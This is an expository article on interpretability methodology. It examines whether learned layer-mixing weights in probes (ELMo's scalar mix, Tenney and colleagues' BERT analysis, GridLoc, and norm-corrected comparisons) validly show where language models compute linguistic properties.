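# Inferring where a neural network computes something from learned layer-mixing weights

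## What layer-mixing weights are and what "where" can mean

Layer-mixing weights are learned numbers, one for each layer of a neural network, that set how much each layer's output counts in a weighted sum. The form now in common use dates from 2018, when researchers in natural language processing wanted to pass the outputs of all a network's layers to another program without choosing one layer first. Within about a year, researchers were also using the weights to infer where in a network some ability sits, such as telling nouns from verbs. They trained a small classifier on the weighted sum and took the layers with large weights as the location of the ability. Whether this inference is valid depends on what the weights measure and on what "where" means.

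### Layers, the residual stream and probes

A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the ones it receives. A token's vector after a given layer is called the layer state. The embedding usually counts as layer 0, so a network with 12 layers has 13 states for every token.

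Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes a result from the vector it receives and adds that result to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The layer state is this total at a given layer, and the layer update is what that layer adds. A layer state can contain a lot of information that its own layer did not add, just as a large bank balance can come from earlier deposits. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

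To find out what a layer state contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes states from a network and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a word is singular or plural. They freeze the network during training, usually so that any learning happens in the probe, as Choenni and Shutova (2020) explain in *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?*. A single-layer probe uses the states of only one layer. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information inside networks. It was less clear what followed from finding that information. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, observed that researchers described good probe scores with words like "readability" and "usability", often without defining them.

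### The scalar mix

The commonest way to combine layers is the scalar mix, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced as part of a system called ELMo. For one token, with layer states h_0 to h_L, the mix is

m = γ (s_0 h_0 + s_1 h_1 + … + s_L h_L), where s_l = exp(a_l) / Σ_k exp(a_k).

Training adjusts the raw numbers a_0 to a_L and the single scale factor γ. The second expression is a softmax, which turns the raw numbers into positive weights that sum to one. With three layers and raw numbers 0, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The factor γ then scales the weighted sum to suit the model receiving it. Peters and colleagues included γ for practical reasons. When they used the top layer alone without γ, training failed completely on one of their tasks.

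ELMo used a two-layer recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, trained to predict words from the text before and after them. The two layers and the embedding gave three vectors per word. Earlier systems had passed on only the top layer's vector. Peters and colleagues had evidence that this lost useful information. A simple classifier labelled parts of speech better from the first recurrent layer than from the second (97.3% accuracy against 96.8%), but the second was better for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 69.0 against 67.4). The mix let every task draw on both layers. It added only four parameters per task in ELMo, or L + 2 for a network with L layers above the embedding.

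ELMo's layer weights were not designed to locate an ability, and the results gave little reason to expect that they would. On SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, a model without ELMo reached an F1 of 80.8 on the development set. Adding the top layer raised it to 84.7, a nearly equal average of all three layers to 85.0, and learned weights to 85.2. Most of the gain came from adding the layers, and learning the weights added only 0.2 points over the nearly equal average. Yet the learned weights at the input of the SQuAD model strongly favoured the first recurrent layer, as Peters and colleagues showed in a short passage near the end of the paper.

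Current work still uses layer mixing for its original purpose. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to a frozen large language model and feed the result to a second network, which turns a document into a small set of additional model weights. They start from a uniform average and adjust the mix during training. Their stated motive is to avoid committing too early to where the useful information is, and they do not use the mix to find that location. In their tests, the learned mix beat the last layer, a middle layer and a plain mean.

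### Weights fitted afterwards and weights inside the model

Two kinds of layer-mixing weights have the same formula. The first kind is trained together with a probe on a finished, frozen network. The network's computation is complete before the layers are mixed, so discarding the weights would not change its output. These weights describe which mix of layers helped the newly trained probe predict the given labels from the network's states.

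In the other kind, the mix is part of the network. Some designs give a later layer a learned weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs as its input, and train the weights along with everything else. The layers and weights adapt to each other during training, and changing a weight can change the model's output. An analyst therefore already knows that the weights are connected to the model, though they may still be a misleading guide to where it computes something.

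ELMo and the system of Zhong and colleagues fall between the two. The larger system uses the mix, but the network whose layers are mixed is frozen and receives nothing back from it. The weights therefore count as fitted afterwards when the claim is about where that frozen network computes something.

### Readable, written, used

An imagined 12-layer transformer is given the phrase "those sheep near the river" and has to predict whether the next word is "drink" or "drinks". "Sheep" is the same in singular and plural, so its embedding does not determine its grammatical number. In this example, layer 3 gets the plural from "those" and adds it to the residual stream at "sheep", where it stays until layer 11 removes it. At layer 8, attention copies it from "sheep" to the position where the model predicts the verb.

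Where, then, is grammatical number in this network? It is written at layer 3, because that layer's update introduces it. It is readable from layer 3 to layer 10, because a probe trained on any of those states of "sheep" could extract it. And it is used at layer 8, because the choice of verb depends on the copy made there. (Strictly, layer 8 works from the state that layer 7 left behind, so an analyst who wants to interfere with the use has to say on which side of the layer.)

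If we fit a scalar mix to predict grammatical number from the states of "sheep", and layers 3 to 10 are equally easy to read, the mix may spread its weight evenly over those eight layers, at 0.125 each. The average layer number under those weights is 6.5, but this network does nothing in particular with number at that depth. The mix may just as well put nearly all its weight on layer 5, or on layer 10, and classify about as well, because nothing in the labels favours layer 3 over the seven later layers that carry its result.

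It is even harder to infer from the weights where the network uses the information. Imagine a second network that has exactly the same states at "sheep" but copies the information to the verb's position at layer 5 instead of layer 8. The mix is fitted only on the states at "sheep" and the labels, which are the same for both networks, so the same training procedure, started from the same point, would return the same weights. We therefore cannot answer all three questions from a single list of weights, and when the weights are fitted on a frozen network, training does not measure use at all.

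The three senses also pick out different layers in real networks, in much the same way. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, studied BERT, a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in masked words, on sentences where it had to choose a verb form that agreed with the subject. Linear probes could read the subject noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. At the masked verb's position, they could not read number at layer 0, and the information built up over the first seven layers. The researchers then erased the directions in the states that carried number, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on BERT's choice of verb. Erasing them at the noun impaired that choice only up to layer 8, while erasing them at the verb's position impaired it only after layer 9.

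In the last layers, the noun's number was still perfectly readable, although this task no longer needed it there. If a mix had been fitted to the noun's states, it would have had a near-perfect source at every depth, and nothing in the fit would have favored the layers that mattered. Lasri and colleagues write that a property must be extractable to be used, but that it can be extractable without being used. They also concede that erasure alone could not show exactly which layers pass the number from noun to verb.

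### The inference from weight to location

The reasoning that takes an analyst from a plot of weights to a claim about location usually runs together three statements:

1. The fitted mix gives layer l a high weight.
2. So layer l contains more information about the property than other layers do.
3. So the network computes the property at layer l.

Choenni and Shutova explicitly state the move from the first to the second as a rule for interpreting their results. They adopted it from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), whose study *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* made this reading popular. Its abstract refers to the "regions responsible for each step" of language analysis.

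Even the first statement assumes that the weight is stable and would come out much the same with another random start or training setup. The step to the second statement also assumes that weights on different layers are in the same units. Each weight multiplies a vector, so a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 50 contributes more to the sum than a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 10. Peters and colleagues knew that ELMo's layers differed in this respect and sometimes normalised them before mixing. The step further assumes that the data determine a single set of weights. If layers 6 and 7 hold nearly the same vector, giving 0.4 to just one of them produces nearly the same mix as giving 0.2 to each, even though the plots of the weights look different.

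The word "information" is also a problem. Each layer computes its states from those of the layer below, so across a whole sentence, a later layer's states cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier layer's. Lasri and colleagues cite a 2020 result that, under a weak assumption, a network's contextual states hold as much information as the original sentence. Depth does change how easily a particular kind of probe can extract the property, and from which token. "More information" in the second statement therefore has to mean "more readable to this probe", which is a narrower claim than most readers will take from it.

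The step to the third statement assumes first that a property readable from a layer's state was put there by that layer's update. In a residual network the state is a running sum, so any earlier layer may have added it. Choenni and Shutova faced this problem when they probed four multilingual models for 25 features of the world's languages, such as the order of subject, object and verb. In two of the models, nearly all the weight fell on the lowest layers, and single-layer probes gave consistent results. In the other two, the weights were nearly flat. Choenni and Shutova allowed that the features might be captured in the lower layers and carried upward intact, or might be spread across the whole model. The weights are consistent with both explanations, even though they place the computation in different layers.

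Second, it assumes that a network uses any property a probe can read from its states. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe after the network and its score does not measure how the network does its own task. In one experiment he reports, researchers trained networks on data where a property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. In another, removing a property that probes read well did not necessarily do much damage to a language model's predictions. But in a study of subject–verb agreement, adjusting a network's states along the direction a probe had found made the network better at agreement, which suggests that the network relied on something the probe had found. A network may well use a property that a probe can read, but it takes an intervention to find out.

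Researchers still move between these statements. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell whether a language model had taken an answer from its prompt or from memory. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, a softmax mix over all layers raised the F1 score to 0.92, from 0.84 with the last layer alone. When the probe read the first token of the answer, its weights peaked at layer 16 in Llama, 19 in Mistral-7B and 21 in Qwen2.5-7B. When it read the last token of the name being asked for, the peaks came earlier, at layers 14, 14 and 18. Brink and colleagues suggest that the later peaks may reflect high-level information "processed in later layers". The peaks are good evidence of which layers the probe favours, but the weights alone don't show where the model processes that information.

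*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) is more cautious. The weights it learned for detecting a language model's false statements were larger in the middle and later layers, as in earlier work, but the paper cautions that the plot of them "is no proof that these layers are useful" for the task. A follow-up experiment trained the detector on two benchmarks in succession, and some runs held the mix fixed after the first. If the learned weights had identified the right layers in general, this should have helped. The average F1 score was 0.51 with the extra training and 0.52 with the mix held fixed, compared with 0.53 for detectors trained in the ordinary way.

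## Fitting a layer mix and summarising its weights

The usual method for inferring where a network computes something from a scalar mix comes from a study of BERT by Tenney and colleagues, who asked whether BERT's layers repeat the stages of an older kind of language software called a pipeline. In a pipeline, one program labels the parts of speech, the next uses those labels to work out the sentence's grammar, and later programs identify names, find who did what to whom, and decide which phrases refer to the same thing.

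### The procedure

The main experiments used BERT-large, which has 24 layers and so 25 states per token, counting the embedding. Tenney and colleagues froze the network, took eight labelling tasks and put them into one format, edge probing: given a sentence with one or two stretches of text (spans) marked in it, predict a label. For the invented sentence "Marie sent her brother a parcel from Paris", the tasks look like this:

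| Task | Marked span or spans | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | sent | past-tense verb |
| Constituents | her brother | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | parcel; sent | direct object |
| Entities | Paris | place |
| Semantic roles | sent; her brother | recipient |
| Coreference | Marie; her | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | sent; Marie | acts on purpose, is aware, … |
| Semantic relations | parcel; Paris | thing and its origin |

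The probe receives only the vectors of the tokens inside the marked spans. When it classifies the relation between "parcel" and "sent", it has no access to the words in between, so it can use information about those words only if BERT has already encoded it in the two vectors.

For each task, Tenney and colleagues trained a new probe and a new scalar mix. Training adjusts both together to reduce the error on the labels, so a layer gains weight when a larger share of it would reduce that probe's error. After training, they read off the 25 weights and took a higher weight as evidence that its layer contains more information about the task.

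### Summary statistics for weights and scores

To compare tasks, Tenney and colleagues reduced each list of weights to its centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by the mix:

C = 0·s_0 + 1·s_1 + 2·s_2 + … + L·s_L.

They read a higher value as a sign that higher layers capture the information the task needs. They also wanted to know at which layer a probe can first get an example right. The weights cannot show this, because they are parameters fitted to the whole training set. A probe on one layer would not show it either, they argued, because the information about a span may be spread across several layers and BERT may discard some of it in higher layers.

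Their second measure, cumulative scoring, therefore uses a whole series of probes. Probe P_0 sees only the embedding, P_1 sees a scalar mix of layers 0 and 1, P_2 a mix of layers 0 to 2, and so on up to P_L, which sees everything. Each probe has its own freshly trained mix. The differential score of a layer is the improvement that comes with adding it,

Δ_l = Score(P_l) − Score(P_{l−1}),

where the score is F1 on held-out data. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these improvements:

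E = (1·Δ_1 + 2·Δ_2 + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L).

The formula ignores what the probe gets right from the embedding alone and what the full probe still gets wrong. Suppose F1 is 60 with the embedding alone, rises to 80 when layer 1 is added, stays there through layer 9, and rises to 90 at layer 10. The improvements are 20 and 10, and the expected layer is (1·20 + 10·10)/30 = 4. Tenney and colleagues call this a "pseudo" expectation because F1 is not an average over examples. Improvements can also be negative. If adding layer 24 lowers F1 by one point in this example, the expected layer falls to (120 − 24)/29, or about 3.3, although the lower layers have not changed. Tenney and colleagues saw such drops, especially in the last one or two layers, and attributed them to overfitting on distracting features.

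The two measures can disagree even in a very simple network. In the "sheep" example, where the plural was readable from layer 3 to layer 10, an even mix over those layers has a centre of gravity of 6.5. With cumulative scoring, the whole improvement comes when layer 3 is added, so the expected layer is 3, where the network wrote the information. The expected layer is correct here because the probe can read the plural as soon as it is written. If the probe could not use what layer 3 wrote until layer 5 had reworked it, the expected layer would be 5.

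A third statistic measures how unevenly the weight lies across the layers. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the weights from a uniform distribution:

K = Σ_l s_l log(s_l · (L + 1)) = log(L + 1) − H(s),

where H is the entropy of the weights. K is zero when all layers have the same weight and reaches its maximum, log(L + 1), when one layer has all of it. Tenney and colleagues computed K for the differential scores as well, after normalising them.

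### What Tenney and colleagues found

Both the centre of gravity and the expected layer put the tasks in roughly the order of a pipeline, with parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base gave the same general order. Its weights for each task were also centred at about the same relative depth as in BERT-large, so a task's position seems to scale with the depth of the network. In ELMo, by contrast, the first recurrent layer got the most weight for all eight tasks.

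The weights tended to be concentrated on a few layers for grammatical tasks and spread out for semantic ones. For semantic relations and proto-roles, the weights were close to uniform and the score kept improving across nearly all the layers. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT represents these properties poorly or whether semantic information is harder to localise.

The two measures gave different depths. For many tasks, the score improved most in layers 1 to 7, but the weights were concentrated on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many easy cases from shallow statistics long before BERT has resolved the hard ones. They also found that the largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still raised the score, particularly for tasks with concentrated weights. The mix thus seems to favour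 the point where the useful information is nearly complete. This suits the probe, but an analyst who takes the weights to show where BERT works out a sentence's grammar will place much of that work several layers too late.

The order is also an average over many examples, and individual sentences can depart from it. In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT-base first labelled "toronto" as a place and later as an organisation, the sports team. According to the conference poster by Tenney and colleagues, the label for the word's semantic role (the one who got "smoked") was settled by layers 2 to 3, while the entity label changed over layers 3 to 7. A strict pipeline would have finished identifying the entity before starting on the role. Tenney and colleagues chose sentences like this one for their ambiguity. In most sentences the labels change little across layers,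 and the embedding alone was enough to get 89% of part-of-speech tags right.

Tenney and colleagues described several limits of their work that are missing from the abstract. They called it exploratory and said it covered essentially one network. They also wrote that a probe may miss a pattern that is present, and that finding a pattern does not show how the network uses it. They recommended combining such probes with studies of behaviour.

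### Different profiles with the same summary

A centre of gravity is an average, so very different lists of weights can have the same centre of gravity. The table gives four possible mixes for a 12-layer network, with K in bits.

| Weights | Centre of gravity | K |
|---|---|---|
| All on layer 6 | 6 | 3.70 |
| Half on layer 5, half on layer 7 | 6 | 2.70 |
| Half on layer 0, half on layer 12 | 6 | 2.70 |
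| Equal on all 13 states | 6 | 0 |

Only the first two profiles support a claim about the middle of the network. In the third, the probe uses only the bare embedding and the final output. Adding K separates the first and last rows from the rest, but not the second from the third, because K doesn't depend on which layers hold the weight. Separating those two requires the full list of weights.

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) found a split profile in networks very early in training. The probes for dependencies, entities and a set of semantic tags gave strong weight to both the early and the late layers, so a centre of gravity would have fallen between them.

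Flat profiles are a more common problem. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) covers 247 tasks on word forms, such as number, case or tense in a given language, using a scalar mix over the 13 states of each of two 12-layer multilingual networks. The lowest entropy for any task was 3.62 bits, against 3.70 for a uniform mix, and the largest weight was never more than 2.24 times the smallest. With a ratio that small, no task's centre of gravity can lie more than about 1.3 layers from the midpoint, whatever the network does. Still, tasks with less even weights in one network tended to have less even weights in the other (a rank correlation of 0.63). In the 50 tasks with the highest ratios of largest to smallest weight, the higher layers had the larger weights, which fits poorly with the view that BERT handles low-level properties like word forms in its lower layers.

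### The reanalysis by Niu, Lu and Penn

Tenney and colleagues judged the order of the tasks from the plots. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested that order statistically. They ranked the eight tasks by their place in the pipeline and correlated the ranks with the published summaries.

| Statistic correlated with pipeline order | Pearson's r | p |
|---|---|---|
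| Centre of gravity of the weights | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| KL divergence of the differential scores from uniform | −0.869 | 0.005 |

So the mixing weights provide almost no statistical support for the pipeline, and the expected layer provides a lot. But with only eight tasks, the mixing weights' correlation of 0.319 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to above 0.8, so it neither confirms nor refutes the order. The flat profiles also lower the correlation. A nearly uniform mix over BERT-large has a centre of gravity near 12 whatever the task, and two tasks at the semantic end of the list, relations and proto-roles, have such a mix. Tenney and colleagues had not placed those two in their sequence. The test still exposes a weakness in the centre of gravity, which assigns a depth even to tasks that have no particular depth.

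Niu and colleagues do not accept the strong correlation for the expected layer either. Every task's differential score peaks in the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it peaks in the very first, so a task can get a high expected layer only through a long tail of small improvements. A task that improved by the same amount at each of the 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5 and count as deeper than a task that improved only at layer 8. The expected layer therefore partly measures how spread out the improvements are, and this spread follows the pipeline order nearly as well (r = −0.869). Niu and colleagues say that the last three, most semantic tasks cannot be localised, and that the expected layer is "more of a layer torque". The claim about localisation may be too strong for coreference, because Tenney and colleagues contrasted ELMo's weakly concentrated coreference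 weights with BERT's.

Their more general objection is that layer numbers are ordinal data, which give the order of the layers but not the distances between them. Averaging them treats the step from layer 1 to layer 2 as equal to the step from layer 20 to layer 21. For example, if one task has all its weight on layer 6 and another has half on layer 1 and half on layer 10, their centres of gravity are 6 and 5.5, so the first task looks deeper. But if each layer after the sixth did twice as much work as each of the first six, layer 10 would have a depth of 14 measured by work done, and the second task would average 7.5 and look deeper.

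Averaging layer numbers is legitimate if the claim is only about how many layers a token has passed through. The objection applies when a researcher treats that count as an amount of processing. Even then, the spacing between layers does not affect which task has the higher average if, at every layer, the deeper task has no more of its weight at or below that layer than the other task has. Researchers can check this condition from the two lists of weights.

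For each task, Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by differential score and computed Kendall's τ, a correlation that depends only on order, between those ranks and depth. A high value means that the improvements shrink steadily as the layers go up. Parts of speech had the highest value, 0.659, and semantic relations the lowest, 0.261. These values correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), though somewhat less strongly than the plain measure of spread did (|r| = 0.869). They judged the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive and thought it fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. With eight tasks, the difference between the two correlations is too small to choose between these accounts.

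### GridLoc and weights for single sentences

A scalar mix uses the same layer weights for every sentence in the dataset. This hides any differences between sentences, so Niu and colleagues built GridLoc, a probe that computes new weights for each sentence in two stages. First, at every layer, a small recurrent network takes the states of all the tokens and gives each token a weight. The weighted sum of the states gives one vector per layer. Then a second set of weights, also passed through a softmax, combines the layer vectors into a single vector for the classifier. The result is a grid of weights over tokens and layers for each sentence.

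They applied it to BERT-base with ten tasks from SentEval, a standard collection. SentEval labels two of the tasks as concerning the surface of the sentence (its length and which words it contains), three as concerning its syntax and five as concerning its meaning. They trained each probe with 20 random seeds for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the weights after each epoch.

The surface tasks favoured lower layers, but the syntactic and semantic tasks were hard to tell apart. The rank correlation between a task's top layer and its place in the pipeline was 0.503 over all ten tasks, but only 0.134 without the surface tasks. An earlier study of the same tasks by Jawahar and colleagues, which used a separate probe for each layer, showed the same pattern. In the reanalysis, removing the surface tasks lowered its correlation from 0.596 to 0.269. Niu and colleagues consider their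 own figures more robust because they rest on 600 readings per task. However, the 30 readings from each training run are not independent, so the effective number per task is closer to 20, the number of seeds.

The layer weights varied greatly from one sentence to the next. In the bigram shift task, where the probe has to detect that two neighbouring words have been swapped, the first three test sentences had widely different weight profiles. Niu and colleagues found the highest-weighted layer for each test sentence and calculated the standard deviation of its position within each task. This ranged from 0.58 layers for syntax tree depth to 2.36 for tense, and was above one layer for six of the ten tasks.

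The spread across sentences also depended on the random seed. On bigram shift, it was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first seed had a cluster of sentences with their highest weight at layer 12. Training time mattered too. In one run on a different task, the average profile did not settle until about the fifteenth epoch, so stopping at the fifth would have given a different profile.

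The weights over tokens were much more stable. For most tasks, the same token got the most weight at nearly every layer, usually for a linguistic reason. The tense probe weighted the verb or its ending, and the subject-number probe weighted the subject noun. The exception was tree depth, where the probe weighted different parts of speech at different layers. Prepositions got most weight around layer 3 on average, and nouns around layer 7. The layer differences in this task are therefore between different kinds of words within one level of the pipeline.

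Niu and colleagues still consider weights of this kind better evidence than probe scores. They object that a probe's score depends on how well the classifier generalises as well as on what the states contain, and that differences between layers can be very small. In the Jawahar study, scores for tense differed by at most 0.3% between layers 6 and 11. Niu and colleagues also argue that attention-style weights avoid overfitting because they are not the training target, and earlier research has generally found them to be good indicators of which features matter.

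The argument about overfitting is not convincing, because training adjusts the weights to reduce the same error as the rest of the probe. They can therefore fit accidents of the training data too, even though they have no target values. GridLoc's attention has many more parameters that can do this than a scalar mix has. The small differences in score are also a problem for the weights. If layers 6 to 11 serve a tense probe almost equally well, shifting weight among them barely changes its score, and the layer with the most weight may then depend on the sentence or the seed. Tense was in fact the task whose top layer varied most between sentences.

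The claim about importance is more plausible, as long as it means importance to the probe. GridLoc's token weights are good evidence for it, because they were stable and a linguist could have predicted most of them. The layer weights were not stable, and nobody knows beforehand which layer a tense probe should weight most heavily.

### Later uses of the weights

*A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) kept the text and the network fixed and changed only the labels. Linguists have several competing schemes for semantic roles. PropBank uses a handful of numbered roles, VerbNet uses about thirty named ones such as Agent, and FrameNet has separate roles, such as Buyer and Seller, for each type of situation. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained probes for all three schemes on multilingual BERT, with one scalar mix for the verb and another for its argument.

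The argument's weights resembled those of a dependency probe under all three labelling schemes. The verb's weights favoured the same layers as dependencies for English PropBank, but for VerbNet and FrameNet they shifted towards lower layers, which probes for word identity also used. Kuznetsov and Gurevych reasonably suggest that this is because VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to groups of verbs with related meanings, so the probe needs information about which verb is present. German PropBank labels, which stay consistent within such groups, gave a profile closer to those of VerbNet and FrameNet. The depth at which BERT appears to handle semantic roles therefore depends partly on the labelling scheme.

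Other researchers have focused on the improvement from layer to layer. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) pairs each cumulative probe with a probe on that layer alone, for a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, dropped the mix and measured how much a probe gains from seeing a layer's state as well as the state just below it, for BERT models in seven languages. On average, the first three layers supplied about 76% of the total gain for parts of speech, and between 61% and 67% for finding a word's grammatical parent or grandparent. This agrees with the early improvements that Tenney and colleagues saw.

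The order of the tasks was less certain. Gains for a word's unusual part-of-speech tags (those other than its most frequent one) came earlier than gains for its usual tags, although Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected them to come later because unusual tags depend more on context. Grandparents did emerge later than parents by the more detailed measure. Neither ordering held in all seven models. The models differed in training data as well as language, so we cannot tell from this study why the order varied.

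Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tracked how the centre of gravity changes during training. They took BERT models from five random starting points, saved at 58 stages over two million training steps, and fitted a linear probe with a layer mix for each of nine tasks at every stage, making 2,610 probes. Between 100 and 1,000 steps, all the tasks' centres of gravity dipped into the lower half of the network. They then climbed until about 10,000 steps and slowly separated until about 500,000. By then, the syntactic tasks had moved towards the middle, topic classification lower, and sentiment and logical inference higher. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the pipeline order emerges quite late, after the tasks have shared layers for much of training.

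By 10,000 steps, the part-of-speech probes had reached over 90% of their final F1 score. Their weights kept changing long after part of speech had become easy to read, so a single snapshot is a poor basis for a general claim about BERT. At step 0, when the network's parameters were still random, probes reached F1 scores above 60 for parts of speech and coreference, probably by memorising words from their embeddings. These probes also had a centre of gravity, as any mix does. A layer profile from an untrained copy is therefore a useful comparison, because it shows how much of the pattern comes from the probe and the data.

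The centres of gravity varied little across the five starting points. This is consistent with the instability in GridLoc, where the seeds changed the probe on one fixed network and the measure was the top layer for individual sentences. An average over layers and sentences can stay nearly the same even when the individual values change. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe their study as correlational and advise anyone interested in a particular task to test it with interventions.

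*Derivational Probing* (2025) makes the most careful use of the expected layer, comparing parts of the same sentence under the same probe. It takes a scalar mix of layers 0 to l, as in cumulative scoring, and trains a linear map so that distances between the mapped word vectors match the distances between those words in the syntax tree. An algorithm rebuilds the tree from the mapped vectors, and the score is the share of correct links. The study calculates the expected layer separately for links inside phrases, such as the subject's noun phrase, and for links between the main verb and its direct dependents. It uses 50,000 single-clause sentences and five random seeds.

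In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases had lower expected layers than the links around the main verb, which suggests that BERT assembles the small phrases first. In GPT-2, a language model that reads from left to right, the two kinds of link had similar expected layers. The same probe recovers both kinds, so different labels or classifiers cannot explain the result in BERT. However, the links around the verb may be harder for a linear map to recover, and the paper acknowledges that it does not fully control for cues from meaning.

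The study also relates this timing to behaviour. On 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid/avoids spicy dishes", BERT-base preferred the correct verb in 984 cases and BERT-large in 983. The links around the verb tended to form earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but later in BERT-large's. The researchers infer that there is a best range of layers for building the overall structure. This inference is tentative at best, because it rests on only 16 failures in BERT-base and 17 in BERT-large, and the two networks differed in opposite directions.

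## Correcting for differences in scale between layers

Raw mixing weights are comparable only between layers whose states have similar lengths (Euclidean norms). In many networks the lengths differ several-fold from layer to layer, so a plot of the raw weights partly reflects those differences.

### Why raw weights depend on length

Suppose we have fitted a probe and its mix to a frozen network. We then multiply every state of layer j by a constant c and leave the other layers alone. The states carry the same information as before, and we can recover the old mixture by dividing layer j's weight by c and then dividing all the weights by their new sum, Z:

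s'_j = s_j / (cZ), and s'_l = s_l / Z for every other layer, where Z = 1 − s_j + s_j / c.

If we also multiply γ by Z, the probe receives the same vector and makes the same predictions. The only softmax input that has to change is a_j, which falls by log c. The two lists of weights can therefore look very different even though they describe the same probe on the same information.

For example, take two equally useful layers with states of length 1 and 10. For both to contribute equally to the sum, the weights have to be 10/11 and 1/11, or about 0.91 and 0.09. An analyst who reads the weights as amounts of information would conclude that the first layer has ten times as much. (Training may also stop before it reaches these values, since the weights usually start out equal and the longer layer dominates the sum at first.)

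The centre of gravity also shifts. In a 12-layer network where all 13 states contribute equally, it is 6 if the states have the same length. If their length grows by the same factor at every layer, the centre falls to 4.4 when the overall growth is fourfold, 3.6 when it is tenfold, and 2.0 when it is hundredfold.

Differences in scale between layers can distort comparisons between tasks even on a single network, where each layer's states have the same length for every task. Suppose one task has all its weight on layer 6, and another has 0.4 on layer 1 and 0.6 on layer 10. Their centres of gravity are 6 and 6.4. If we double the length of layer 10's states, the second task's weights become 0.57 and 0.43 and its centre falls to 4.9, which reverses the order of the tasks. The second task's centre will stay at least as deep as the first's under any rescaling if the ratio of the second task's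 weight to the first's never falls from one layer to the next.

### XLNet's embedding layer

A disputed result about XLNet shows the problem. XLNet is a transformer trained to predict the words of a sentence in shuffled order. In *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained probes with a scalar mix on four families of networks. For coreference, two of the three kinds of probe they plotted gave the highest weight to the embedding layer of the large version of XLNet, and these two also performed best for that model. This is surprising because an embedding contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. Toshniwal and colleagues called the result odd but did not explain it.

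In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) ran the same 500 tokens through the 12-layer versions of BERT and XLNet, measured the length of the state vectors at each layer, and averaged over three such runs. The vectors had about the same length throughout BERT but varied greatly in XLNet, whose embeddings were far shorter than any later state. The researchers concluded that the high weight on XLNet's embeddings compensates for their short length and does not indicate how much information they contain. They warned that even BERT's small differences in length could affect the weights.

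They also refitted the mixes for BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA after normalising the states. They gave the new weights only as a plot in an appendix, and based their conclusions on minimum description length probing, a different method that Voita and Titov introduced in 2020.

This method measures how few bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the network's states. Without a probe, sending N labels with K possible values takes N·log₂K bits. With a probe, the sender first trains it on a small part of the data and uses its predictions to encode the next part, then retrains it on everything sent so far and continues. The code is shorter when the probe predicts well and when it learns the task from few examples, so the method measures how easily a probe can extract the property as well as the probe's final accuracy. Fayyaz and colleagues report compression, the length of the code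 without a probe divided by the length with one. A compression of 1 means the states did not help. Each layer gets its own probe, so a layer's result does not depend on how weight is divided among the layers.

The table shows the layer with the highest compression for each task, with the compression in brackets. ELECTRA is a transformer trained to detect words that another network has replaced.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
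|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 (15.25) | 6 (14.13) | 8 (16.15) |
| Entities | 9 (16.87) | 4 (15.46) | 6 (16.88) |
| Semantic roles | 7 (13.94) | 4 (13.32) | 7 (14.44) |
| Coreference | 9 (4.58) | 9 (3.97) | 10 (5.88) |
| Semantic relations | 9 (3.04) | 10 (2.97) | 8 (3.37) |

For coreference, XLNet's embedding layer has the lowest compression of its 13 states, at 2.65, while layers 4 to 9 all lie between 3.88 and 3.97. This is strong evidence that the embedding layer's high weight does not reflect a high concentration of information. The evidence is slightly indirect, because Toshniwal and colleagues observed the weight in the larger XLNet. A layer that does poorly alone can also add information to a mix, such as the exact identity of the word.

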